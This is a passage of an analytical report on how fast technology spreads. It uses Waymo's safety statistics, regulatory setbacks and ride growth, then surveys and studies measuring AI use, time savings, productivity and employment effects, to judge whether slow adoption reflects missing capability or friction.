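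Waymo's American competitors are much smaller. Amazon's Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas only in 2025, and Tesla started in Austin the same year. The closest rival in size, Baidu's Apollo Go in China, reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, a level Waymo had reached that April. The two companies operate under very different national rules but reached the same scale within about six months, which suggests that American regulation was not the main reason for the delay.

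### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, using data from 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

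Waymo produced these figures itself, but it uses crash reports that federal law requires, publishes the data, and counts crashes regardless of fault. Its method has also appeared in peer-reviewed papers. One debatable choice is raising the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The serious-injury comparison has no such adjustment, but it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

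The comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas and leaves out freeways and snow. Analysts similarly caution that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The data are therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets they use, but much weaker evidence about how they would do elsewhere.

### Why safety takes so many miles to prove

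Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, worked out how far would be enough. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car has a chance F of causing a death in any one mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with confidence C that the car is no more deadly than people are, it has to drive

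n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

miles without a death. With C at 95% and F at 1.09 per 100 million, n is 275 million miles. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of getting that far.

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. FutureSearch puts Waymo's driving at 6 million miles a week in November 2026, and at that rate the same distance would take 46 weeks. So a company can't collect the evidence until it has a large fleet on public roads, and regulators would like to see the evidence before they allow a large fleet.

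One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Fault also matters. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco caused a fatal pile-up that included an empty, stationary Waymo, and a comparison that ignores fault would have to count that crash.

How much safer the car is makes an even larger difference. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car 20% less deadly than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that it was any safer, which would take Waymo 36 years at its November rate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that such calculations use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection hardly affects the 11-billion-mile figure, since about 99 deaths would be expected over that distance, but it matters a lot for a very safe car. With exact probabilities,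 a car that is 80% less deadly needs only about 580 million miles, which Waymo could drive in under two years.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence on them accumulates sooner. Kalra and Paddock estimate that 161 million miles of driving are enough to detect a 20% reduction in the rate of reported injuries.

All these sums assume that the same driver covers every mile. Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software, and a new version could be better or worse than the average of the old ones. Miles on city streets also can't prove that a car is safe on a freeway.

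### Rare situations and the freeway ban

Waymo's experience on freeways shows that a car with an excellent record can still fail in an unusual situation. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 but stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). It filed a software recall for 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company paused freeway rides everywhere.

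Nobody was hurt when the three cars entered the closure on US 101, but the department called the operations an imminent hazard. The ban is a friction in the sense that a regulator imposed it, but its cause was a missing capability. Six months after the company had tried to fix the problem, the cars still did not reliably recognise a closed road. Counting every month a company spends without a permit as regulatory delay would therefore overstate the effect of regulation.

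Cruise's withdrawal had mixed causes too. A human driver hit the pedestrian first and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath. Few engineers would have thought to test for that. But regulators also accused Cruise of withholding part of the crash video, and the loss of trust was probably as damaging as the crash.

### Other causes of delay

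Permits take time. In California, a company needs approval from one agency to run driverless cars and from another to carry passengers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the second agency approved a much larger service area of 18 counties only in August 2026. Liability matters too, because a company that removes the driver becomes responsible for the driving. Before entering Europe, Waymo arranged insurance and claims handling with Allianz Partners.

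Each new city also needs preparation. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes Waymo first mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers. This stage is getting shorter. Waymo began testing without a driver near Phoenix in 2017 and opened the service to the public three years later. In July 2026 it announced that driverless rides for employees would soon begin in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas. The service opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September. Mapping was probably a real constraint on the first few cities but is a minor one now.

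Waymo says that its remote staff only give a car extra information when it signals for help, though some people suspect that they drive the cars. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California stopped for such help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. If each stop took a remote worker five minutes, the help would take about 13,500 hours, compared with 2.2 million hours to drive the same 33.3 million miles at an average of 15 miles an hour. Remote help would then need less than 1% of the labour of driving, though the company also has to pay staff to wait for calls and to clean, charge and recover the cars. The rate per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, so the number of calls is growing with the mileage.

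The cost of the cars limits how fast a fleet can grow. Alphabet put $13 billion into the latest funding round for its subsidiary Waymo, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter had no rider aboard and so earned no fare, up from 41.1% in the second.

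Public hostility has had a smaller effect so far. The Los Angeles protests of 2025 reduced ridership only until that September. A crash that killed several passengers could increase the effect, but the past few years provide no basis for estimating by how much.

### Missing capability or friction

How much of the delay came before the capability existed depends on which capability a forecaster has in mind.

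| Capability | First shown | Time until Waymo gave 500,000 rides a week |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a long desert course without a driver | 2005 | About 20 years |
| Complete one trip on public streets with nobody at the wheel | 2015 | About 10 years |
| Serve the public in part of one city with nobody at the wheel | 2020 | About 5 years |
| Drive anywhere a person can, including freeways and snow | Not yet | Not applicable |

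Someone who thinks friction caused most of the delay can point to the 2015 ride in Austin. The car did what Brin had promised, but the public waited five more years for a driverless service and another five for a large one. On this reading, the technology already worked in 2015, and the next ten years were spent proving it, getting permits and building a fleet.

Arizona is good evidence against that reading. The state explicitly allowed cars with nobody at the wheel from 2018, but when Waymo launched its paid service there that December, it kept employees in the driver's seat. Waymo had a strong financial reason to remove them, since their wages cancelled much of the benefit of automation. It still waited almost two more years to offer driverless rides to the public, most plausibly because it did not yet trust the cars to handle every trip.

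The cars' lack of reliability probably explains most of the delay up to 2020. A trip without a crash in 2015 showed that the car could drive, but a service giving thousands of rides a day needs cars that almost never fail, consistent with the earlier section on reliability. After 2020 the causes are harder to separate. Waymo was giving only about 10,000 rides a week by May 2023. It still had to learn new cities and weather, but it also had to wait for approvals, cars and money.

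### Whether the learning had to be slow

If reliability was the main problem, a forecaster needs to know why it took so long to achieve and whether other kinds of AI will need as long. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their argument, notes that AlphaZero surpassed every human player after about three hours of training. Cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software drives in harder conditions and collects better data. But a mistake on the road, unlike one in a simulated game, can kill someone. Developers could therefore make each round of driving only somewhat larger than the last, and the whole process took more than two decades.

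Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever mistakes have serious consequences and simulation is poor. Growth can still become fast under this limit. If each round takes six months and lets a company double its driving, ten rounds multiply the driving by about 1,000 in five years. The early years look like failure because a tiny fleet is still small after it doubles.

AI Futures replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them passably after 10 or 20 hours. Twenty hours at 25 miles an hour is 500 miles, whereas Waymo's cars had driven a million miles without a driver by early 2023 and many more with one. AI Futures attributes the difference to poor data efficiency, meaning that the software learns little from each mile. It sees no reason why future systems couldn't match or exceed human data efficiency. If they did, the two decades would be a poor guide to how long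 they would take to learn.

The comparison with teenagers is a little unfair, since they have spent 16 years learning how people and objects move before they first drive. They also crash much more often than experienced drivers. Still, a person who drove into a construction zone would probably learn to avoid the next one, whereas the self-driving cars that did so in May needed a software recall, so AI Futures is right that present systems learn inefficiently. The shorter preparation for new cities suggests that they are becoming more efficient, at least on familiar kinds of street.

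Even a system that learned to drive in 20 hours would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show statistically that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. Teenagers don't have to provide this evidence, partly because each one drives a single car, while a fault in Waymo's software affects thousands of cars at once.

Better simulation could reduce the miles needed. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. But a simulation of past human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make. For AI in general, the safety limit therefore looks strongest where failures are rare, serious and hard to simulate. It gives little reason to expect a 20-year delay for software that writes code, where tests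 can find many mistakes before they do harm.

### How fast the service has grown

Waymo has published enough ride counts to calculate how fast its service has grown. If rides grow from a to b over t months, the doubling time is

t × ln 2 / ln(b / a)

eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives 10,000 rides a week for May 2023, and Oh, in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, gives 50,000 for May 2024. The count passed 100,000 that August, as Mathews (2024), in *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership*, reported. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* has the figures for April 2025 and March 2026. Waymo has since said only that it gives more than half a million rides a week, so the last row uses FutureSearch's estimate of the true number.

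| Period | Rides a week | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to May 2024 | 10,000 to 50,000 | 5 months |
| May to August 2024 | 50,000 to 100,000 | 3 months |
| August 2024 to April 2025 | 100,000 to 250,000 | 6 months |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 250,000 to 500,000 | 11 months |
| March to November 2026 | 500,000 to between 550,000 and 700,000 | 16 to 58 months |

Waymo's weekly rides doubled every six months on average over the whole period to March 2026, but growth clearly slowed during that time. From August 2024 to March 2026, Waymo added roughly 20,000 weekly rides each month, which is closer to linear than exponential growth. eWeek extended the earlier trend and concluded that Waymo could reach a million rides a week by early 2026, but it was giving about 400,000 that February. Waymo's own target was a million by the end of 2026, which FutureSearch considers highly improbable.

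California's official data show the same slowdown. Waymo gave 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, a record and 50% more than a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months. The freeway pause caused part of the summer weakness. Rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September after freeway trips resumed. September was still only 8% above April's peak.

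Mileage can mislead forecasters who use it to fill the gaps between ride counts. FutureSearch reports that Waymo's weekly miles rose by about half between the second quarter and late November, and takes this as a sign that rides grew too. In California, however, miles rose 18% in the third quarter while rides fell 3%, because so much of the extra driving was without passengers.

### The share of all driving

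Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. Waymo drives 6 million miles a week, or about 312 million a year, which is just under 0.01% of the total. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger.

Reaching 10% of American driving would take about ten more doublings. That means five years if the doubling time returns to six months, ten years if it is one year, and 17 years at California's recent rate. All three estimates assume growth doesn't slow further, although the S-shaped curves of earlier technologies suggest it eventually will.

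Counting the cars needed is a more concrete way to judge those dates. Each Waymo now covers about 70,000 miles a year, so even 1% of American driving would require around 475,000 cars, more than 100 times the present fleet. Someone would have to build, finance, charge and clean them, and better driving software would do little to speed up that work.

The national share is the right figure for forecasting road deaths or total driving jobs, but it can badly mislead a taxi driver in San Francisco. More than 1,200 of Waymo's cars operate in that region, while most American cities have none. A forecast about local fares or taxi work should use local ride counts, which may show a large effect many years before national statistics do.

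## Reading the figures on AI adoption and its effects

Waymo's ride counts show fairly clearly how far self-driving cars have spread. AI software has no equivalent count, since people use it for anything from checking a sentence to writing a whole program. Surveys since late 2025 put American use between 18% and 78%, depending on the question and who was asked. Most of these figures are defensible, but people often quote them as evidence for things they don't measure.

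A forecaster should keep four measures apart:

- **Use** is whether a person or firm uses AI at all.
- **Intensity** is how much they use it, for example in what share of their working hours.
- **Change in the work** is what they do differently as a result, such as finishing sooner or no longer passing a task to a colleague.
- **Measured effects** are changes in output, productivity, pay or employment.

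A high figure for one of these measures is weak evidence of a high figure for the next. An accountant who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, but that use may not change the firm's output at all.

### Why surveys of AI use disagree

| What the survey counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | Early May 2026 | 19.8% |
| US workers who used generative AI for their job in the past week | Second quarter of 2026 | 39.2% |
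| US workers who have used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks | March 2026 | 55% |
| Firms in four countries that use AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| US workers whose employer uses AI | November 2025 | 78% |

Part of the disagreement comes from whether a survey counts firms or people. In a hypothetical economy of ten firms, one firm has 91 employees and uses AI, while the other nine have one employee each and don't. Here 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of employees work for a firm that does. If 40 people at the large firm use AI themselves, 40% of all workers use it.

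The US has a milder version of this pattern. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve Board note. Large firms also use AI the most. The 19.8% comes from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which counts every firm equally, while the 78% comes from an Atlanta Fed survey of executives that gives more weight to firms with more employees. Allen thinks such differences are probably the main reason the surveys disagree.

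They seem to explain less than that. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the months around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. The weighted figure is still 46 points below what the executives reported at about the same time. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from who answered and how they understood the question. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report AI use, while people answering the Census survey may leave out minor uses.

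A change in a survey's wording can also look like growth in adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function. Just under 10% of firms said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 18% said yes to the new one at the end of the year. A chart that joined the two series would show adoption nearly doubling within months, mostly because the question had changed.

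The share of firms using AI, measured with the new wording throughout, rose only slowly from December 2025 to May 2026, staying between 17% and 20%. Among firms with fewer than 20 employees, the share did not change significantly. A chart by Dror Poleg of Census data up to 9 August shows use ranging from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

Survey estimates of how many workers use AI depend heavily on how often someone must use it to be counted as a user. In a Gallup poll from early 2026, reported in The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026), 50% of employed adults used AI at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week, and 13% daily.

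Two of the worker surveys agree closely when compared on the same question. The 55% comes from the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), but 30% of those users had not used AI at work in the past week, which leaves 38.5% of workers who had. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports a figure of 39.2% from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey that economists use to track generative AI.

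Other gaps between surveys are harder to explain. The Federal Reserve's household survey found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job in October 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). A month later, the Real-Time Population Survey put the share at 41%. The trend within one survey is therefore more reliable than the level any survey reports.

### How much of the work involves AI

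Many firms and workers use AI, but they tend to use it lightly. Generative AI assisted 6.3% of American working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

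The most detailed evidence comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, an August 2026 Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis working paper by Bick, Blandin and colleagues. They showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they performed and which ones AI helped with. They call the result "widespread but shallow". Equitable Growth's 2026 summary of the paper, which has the same title, reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But among the people who perform a given task, the share using AI for it exceeds 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks and 70% for none.

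The survey also tests the "exposure" scores that many forecasts rely on. These scores rate occupations by how much of their work AI could affect, so they are close to measures of capability. Depending on the score, they explain between 5% and 53% of the differences in AI use across occupations. One score predicts that 61% of medical secretaries use AI, but only 16.8% do, probably in part because they handle private records. About 71% of special education teachers use it, roughly double the prediction, because they do a lot of planning and writing and have some freedom in how they work. Even in the same job, some people use AI for many tasks and others for none.

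AI companies measure use by sorting people's chats into work tasks. Their results correlate weakly with the survey and with one another (below 0.4 in every pair). Bick and colleagues attribute this to the sorting, because software usually can't tell a user's job from a chat. It classified more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. A lawyer polishing a contract, for example, would normally count as drafting legal documents rather than editing documents. Chat logs are therefore a poor guide to which occupations use AI, though they can show what people ask it to do.

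### What workers do differently

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) describes a July survey of 1,106 employed adults. One in five said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. This is real substitution, though a colleague may have lost one task rather than a job.

These workers reported that a task took less time in 37% of cases when AI helped with part of it, and in 53% of cases when AI did most or all of it. About one in six tasks took longer than before, perhaps because people had started doing the work more thoroughly.

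The Census Bureau asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it. About 25% said less than one, 31% said one to two, 15% said three to four, and 15% said more than four. Another 10% had saved no time and 3% had lost some. The average is about 1.8 hours, if we use the middle of each bracket, five hours for the top one, and a loss of one hour for the last group. Spread over all workers, including the 61.5% who had not used AI that week, this comes to about 1.8% of a 40-hour week.

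### From hours of use to productivity

The productivity gain is roughly h × g, where h is the share of working hours in which workers use AI assistance and g is the gain in output during those hours.

The best-known version of this calculation dates from 2024, when the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. They then set g at 25%, the median result of five randomised studies, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*. This gives a gain of between 0.125% and 0.875%. The 25% is an increase in output per hour, equivalent to a 20% time saving on the same job, although people sometimes call the 25% itself a time saving.

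The published version, Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), raised the range for late 2024 to 1–7% of hours. With the 6.3% from 2026 and the same g, the gain is about 1.6%.

Workers' own reports of time saved provide another estimate. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that AI saved 1.41% of all working hours in late 2024 and 2.17% in the second quarter of 2026. If people spent all the saved time working, output per hour would be about 2.2% higher than without AI. Dividing 2.17 by 6.3 gives an implied g of 34%, somewhat more than the randomised studies found.

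Hours saved do not turn into output one for one. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) used wage data and a standard model of the economy to convert the earlier saving of 1.4% of hours into a productivity gain of 1.1%. At the same ratio, a saving of 2.17% of hours would give a productivity gain of about 1.7%.

| Inputs | Gain in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2024 estimate: 0.5% to 3.5% of hours × 25% | 0.125% to 0.875% |
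| Late 2024, published version: 1% to 7% of hours × 25% | 0.25% to 1.75% |
| 2026: 6.3% of hours × 25% | 1.6% |
| 2026: reported time savings, all spent on work | 2.2% |
| 2026: reported time savings, converted at the St. Louis Fed's ratio | 1.7% |

These gains are all relative to an economy without generative AI, so they have built up over more than three years. Reported savings rose from 1.81% of hours in the second quarter of 2025 to 2.17% a year later, which would have added at most 0.36 percentage points to that year's productivity growth. National productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

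The true gain could easily be smaller. The quarterly survey's lowest answer is "less than 1 additional hour", so people whom AI slowed down can't report lost time. Reports of time saved can also be badly wrong, as METR's trial with experienced programmers showed. And employees who finish early without telling anyone may take a longer break, which benefits them but doesn't show up in output statistics.

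It could also be larger, because the question covers only the time needed for the same amount of work, and leaves out better work and work that nobody would have attempted without AI. Hours are also a poor measure for agents, since one that runs overnight may do a great deal without assisting anyone during working hours.

### Effects on productivity so far

In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives said AI had not changed their firm's productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% said the same of employment. Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as sales per employee, which can change by several percent because of prices or one large order. An executive could easily miss a 2% gain, so these answers are better evidence against large effects than against small ones.

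The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The US figure was 2.25%, which is still less than one percentage point a year. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes a later survey of US executives by the Atlanta and Richmond Feds. Those executives reported productivity gains, but the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived.

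Industry statistics are inconclusive about whether AI has raised productivity. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, grouped US industries by their exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the more exposed group, which includes finance and information, but the gap has not clearly widened. Finance may have been improving faster than construction for reasons unrelated to AI. Highfill and Samuels, in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, found in their main analysis that AI raised industry productivity, but the result was weaker when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

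US productivity growth has picked up in recent years. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve Board staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the causes mostly predate generative AI and that AI's own effect seems small so far. They nevertheless think large and lasting effects are likely.

### Effects on employment

The strongest evidence that the effects are small comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including accountants, teachers and programmers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared how these changed for chatbot users and non-users. They found no significant effect on either in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger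 than about 1%. Users reported saving around 3% of their time. The records end in 2024, so the study doesn't cover the agents that followed.

The most worrying evidence concerns young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records from ADP, a large payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13% relative to the least exposed, even after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

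These findings are compatible. The Danish study mainly covers people who already had jobs, while a fall in hiring hurts people without jobs most. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that American firms have hired fewer young workers rather than laying people off. Suppose ten of a firm's 100 employees leave each year and ten beginners replace them. If the firm hires only eight beginners one year, total employment falls by 2%, but the number of new entrants falls by 20%. A fall in hiring that matters a great deal to new graduates could therefore be hard to see in a national employment figure.

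AI may still not be the cause. The American study measures each occupation's exposure to AI, which predicts use imperfectly, and does not observe whether each employer used AI. Hiring was also weak for other reasons. Barr (2026) noted in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that job creation was near zero over 2025. Young people suffer first when firms stop hiring. The pattern also may not hold everywhere, judging by the title of Kauhanen and Rouvinen's *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (2026).

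Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their work in June 2026, accept that AI is having some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but describe the overall effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed. Executives in the four-country survey expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while American employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

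### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone had expected too little of AI, though its slow effects might suggest the opposite. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares his own forecasts with those of AI experts, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events).

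| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
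| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks with AI assistance at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP or employment by now | None (most forecasters) | None so far |

Deployment has therefore exceeded many forecasts, in both revenue and use. Forecasters greatly underestimated scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but were roughly right about GDP. Someone who had known in 2025 how quickly test scores would rise, and had predicted earlier economic effects as a result, would have made a worse economic forecast.

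Todd's scoring depends on which predictions he chose. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined another group of forecasters, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual figure was 40.7%. The group's medians were mostly close, though too low on some other tests.

Todd also acknowledges that his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. His forecast that AI will assist 12% of work by 2027 looks doubtful too, if he means the same measure as the St. Louis Fed's share of hours. That share has been rising by about 1.3 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would reach only about 8% by the end of 2027.

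### How revenue can soar while the economy barely changes

US output is a little over $30 trillion a year, so $100 billion in revenue is about 0.3% of it, and some of that revenue comes from other countries. An industry that small can double in a year and hardly affect total growth.

Revenue also measures what customers pay, which may be very different from what they gain. A productivity gain of 1.7% would be worth more than $500 billion a year to the US, several times the two companies' revenue. Either users are getting far more than they pay for, or much of the time they report saving never becomes output. But a firm that spends heavily on a failed experiment adds to an AI company's revenue and gains nothing.

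A small group of heavy users can account for a lot of the growth. In *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, a June 2026 interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, Jack Clark said that Anthropic's engineers were writing about eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2024. If other software companies do the same, spending on AI will rise sharply while the share of firms using it, as measured by the Census Bureau, stays the same. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more output. Clark said that the extra code broke the system Anthropic uses to merge changes, and engineers had to stop and repair it. Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, added that many business customers can't automate complicated work until they give the model the information it needs.

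Growth from building data centres can be mistaken for evidence that using AI has raised productivity. Soto and colleagues estimate that software, computers, data centres and power facilities contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026, although imports of equipment offset much of this in some quarters. That growth came from building AI's infrastructure and would have appeared even if nobody had become more productive by using AI.

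### Slow diffusion, a J-curve or small gains

AI's small effects so far have at least three possible explanations. AI may not yet be used in enough work to have a large effect. Firms may be in the early part of a productivity J-curve, when unrecorded spending on training and redesign hides the gains. Or AI may save time on tasks without adding much to what firms produce. National productivity figures can't distinguish between these, but more detailed data could.

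| Evidence | If diffusion is slow | If there is a J-curve | If the real gains are small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working hours that AI assists | Low | High enough to matter in firms that are reorganising | High, with little change in output |
| Heavy users compared with similar firms | Already more productive | Level or behind at first, then ahead | No lasting difference |
| Spending on training and redesign | Low in most firms | Large compared with spending on AI itself | Could be high or low |
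| Firms that have used AI for several years | Extend it to more work | Extend it and see productivity rise | Cut back, or keep it for minor tasks |

Slow diffusion is currently the main explanation for flat productivity statistics. With AI assisting 6.3% of hours, even a 34% gain in each of those hours raises productivity by only about 2%, so a boom would be surprising whether or not the other explanations are also true. If AI assisted 25% of hours and the gain per hour stayed at 25%, productivity would be about 6% higher. That would be hard to miss, so slow diffusion would no longer explain flat statistics well. At the recent pace, AI would take about 15 years to reach that share, though adoption often speeds up in the middle of an S-curve.

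There is less evidence for a J-curve. Baslandze and colleagues found that most firms using AI rent it from suppliers and have invested little capital of their own. This doesn't rule out a J-curve, because staff time spent on redesigning work would not show up as capital. The Census Bureau's AI supplement, which began in November 2025, asks firms about training, changes to workflow and new technology investments. Researchers could link those answers to each firm's later sales and employment to see whether the firms that reorganised grew faster than the others.

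Small but real gains are the hardest explanation to test, because workers who report saving time and firms that report no gain may both be right. The best test would be to randomly assign AI to some teams or branches and measure what each whole unit delivers to customers over a year or more. Trials that time a single task can't show whether workers used the saved time to produce more, do better work or take longer breaks.

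## Judging whether AI will speed its own adoption

The last few sections describe delays in adopting technologies that could not help with their own adoption. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, and an office computer could not choose between two departments' definitions of a completed order. A sufficiently capable AI might learn a firm's procedures, write the code that connects it to the firm's systems, and train the staff. Reorganisation, the cause of delay most likely to recur with AI, would then get faster as AI improved, and lags measured on older technologies would overestimate the lag for AI.

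### The drop-in worker argument

A **drop-in worker** is an AI that a firm can take on like a new employee, without first rebuilding its software or procedures. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, uses the idea to argue that slow adoption is mostly a sign of missing capability:

1. Firms hire people all the time, although it is hard to tell good applicants from bad ones and a bad choice is expensive.
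2. An AI as capable as a person would be easier to take on. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what its other copies had learned, and a firm that had tested one copy could run many more.
3. Firms would therefore adopt such an AI very quickly and spend trillions of dollars a year on it.
4. They spend far less than that, so today's AI is not as capable as a person.

Patel calls explanations that rely on slow diffusion "cope", meaning a comforting excuse. He also quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who notes that skilled immigrants join an economy immediately and argues that AGI could do whatever they do.

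Patel thinks the main missing capability is learning on the job. He describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and training a separate model for every small task in every laboratory would cost more than it saved. A person can learn the task from a few corrections. A problem that a manager attributes to technical integration may therefore be a limit of the AI.

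The argument is weakest at its third step. Hiring is easy partly because law and business are already set up for people. Workers come with licences, references and contracts, and customers can sue them. None of this is true of an equally skilled AI. Immigrants don't always join an economy immediately either, since a foreign-trained doctor usually has to pass exams and repeat some training before practising in the US. Firms also tend to hire a few people at a time. A company of 500 that took on 5,000 new employees in a month would need a long time to work out what they should do, however able they were.

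The fourth step relies on the gap between AI companies' revenue and what human-level AI would earn, and that gap is shrinking. In December 2025 Patel put it at four orders of magnitude. He later estimated that all human wages total more than $50 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached $100 billion by July 2026, about one five-hundredth of that total, so the gap is now under three orders of magnitude. It is still large enough to show that AI does not yet replace most workers.

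### Amodei's answer

In early 2026, Patel put the charge to Anthropic's chief executive in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that AI's capability is growing exponentially and so is its spread through the economy, which he called "extremely fast, but not instant". Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold each year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025.

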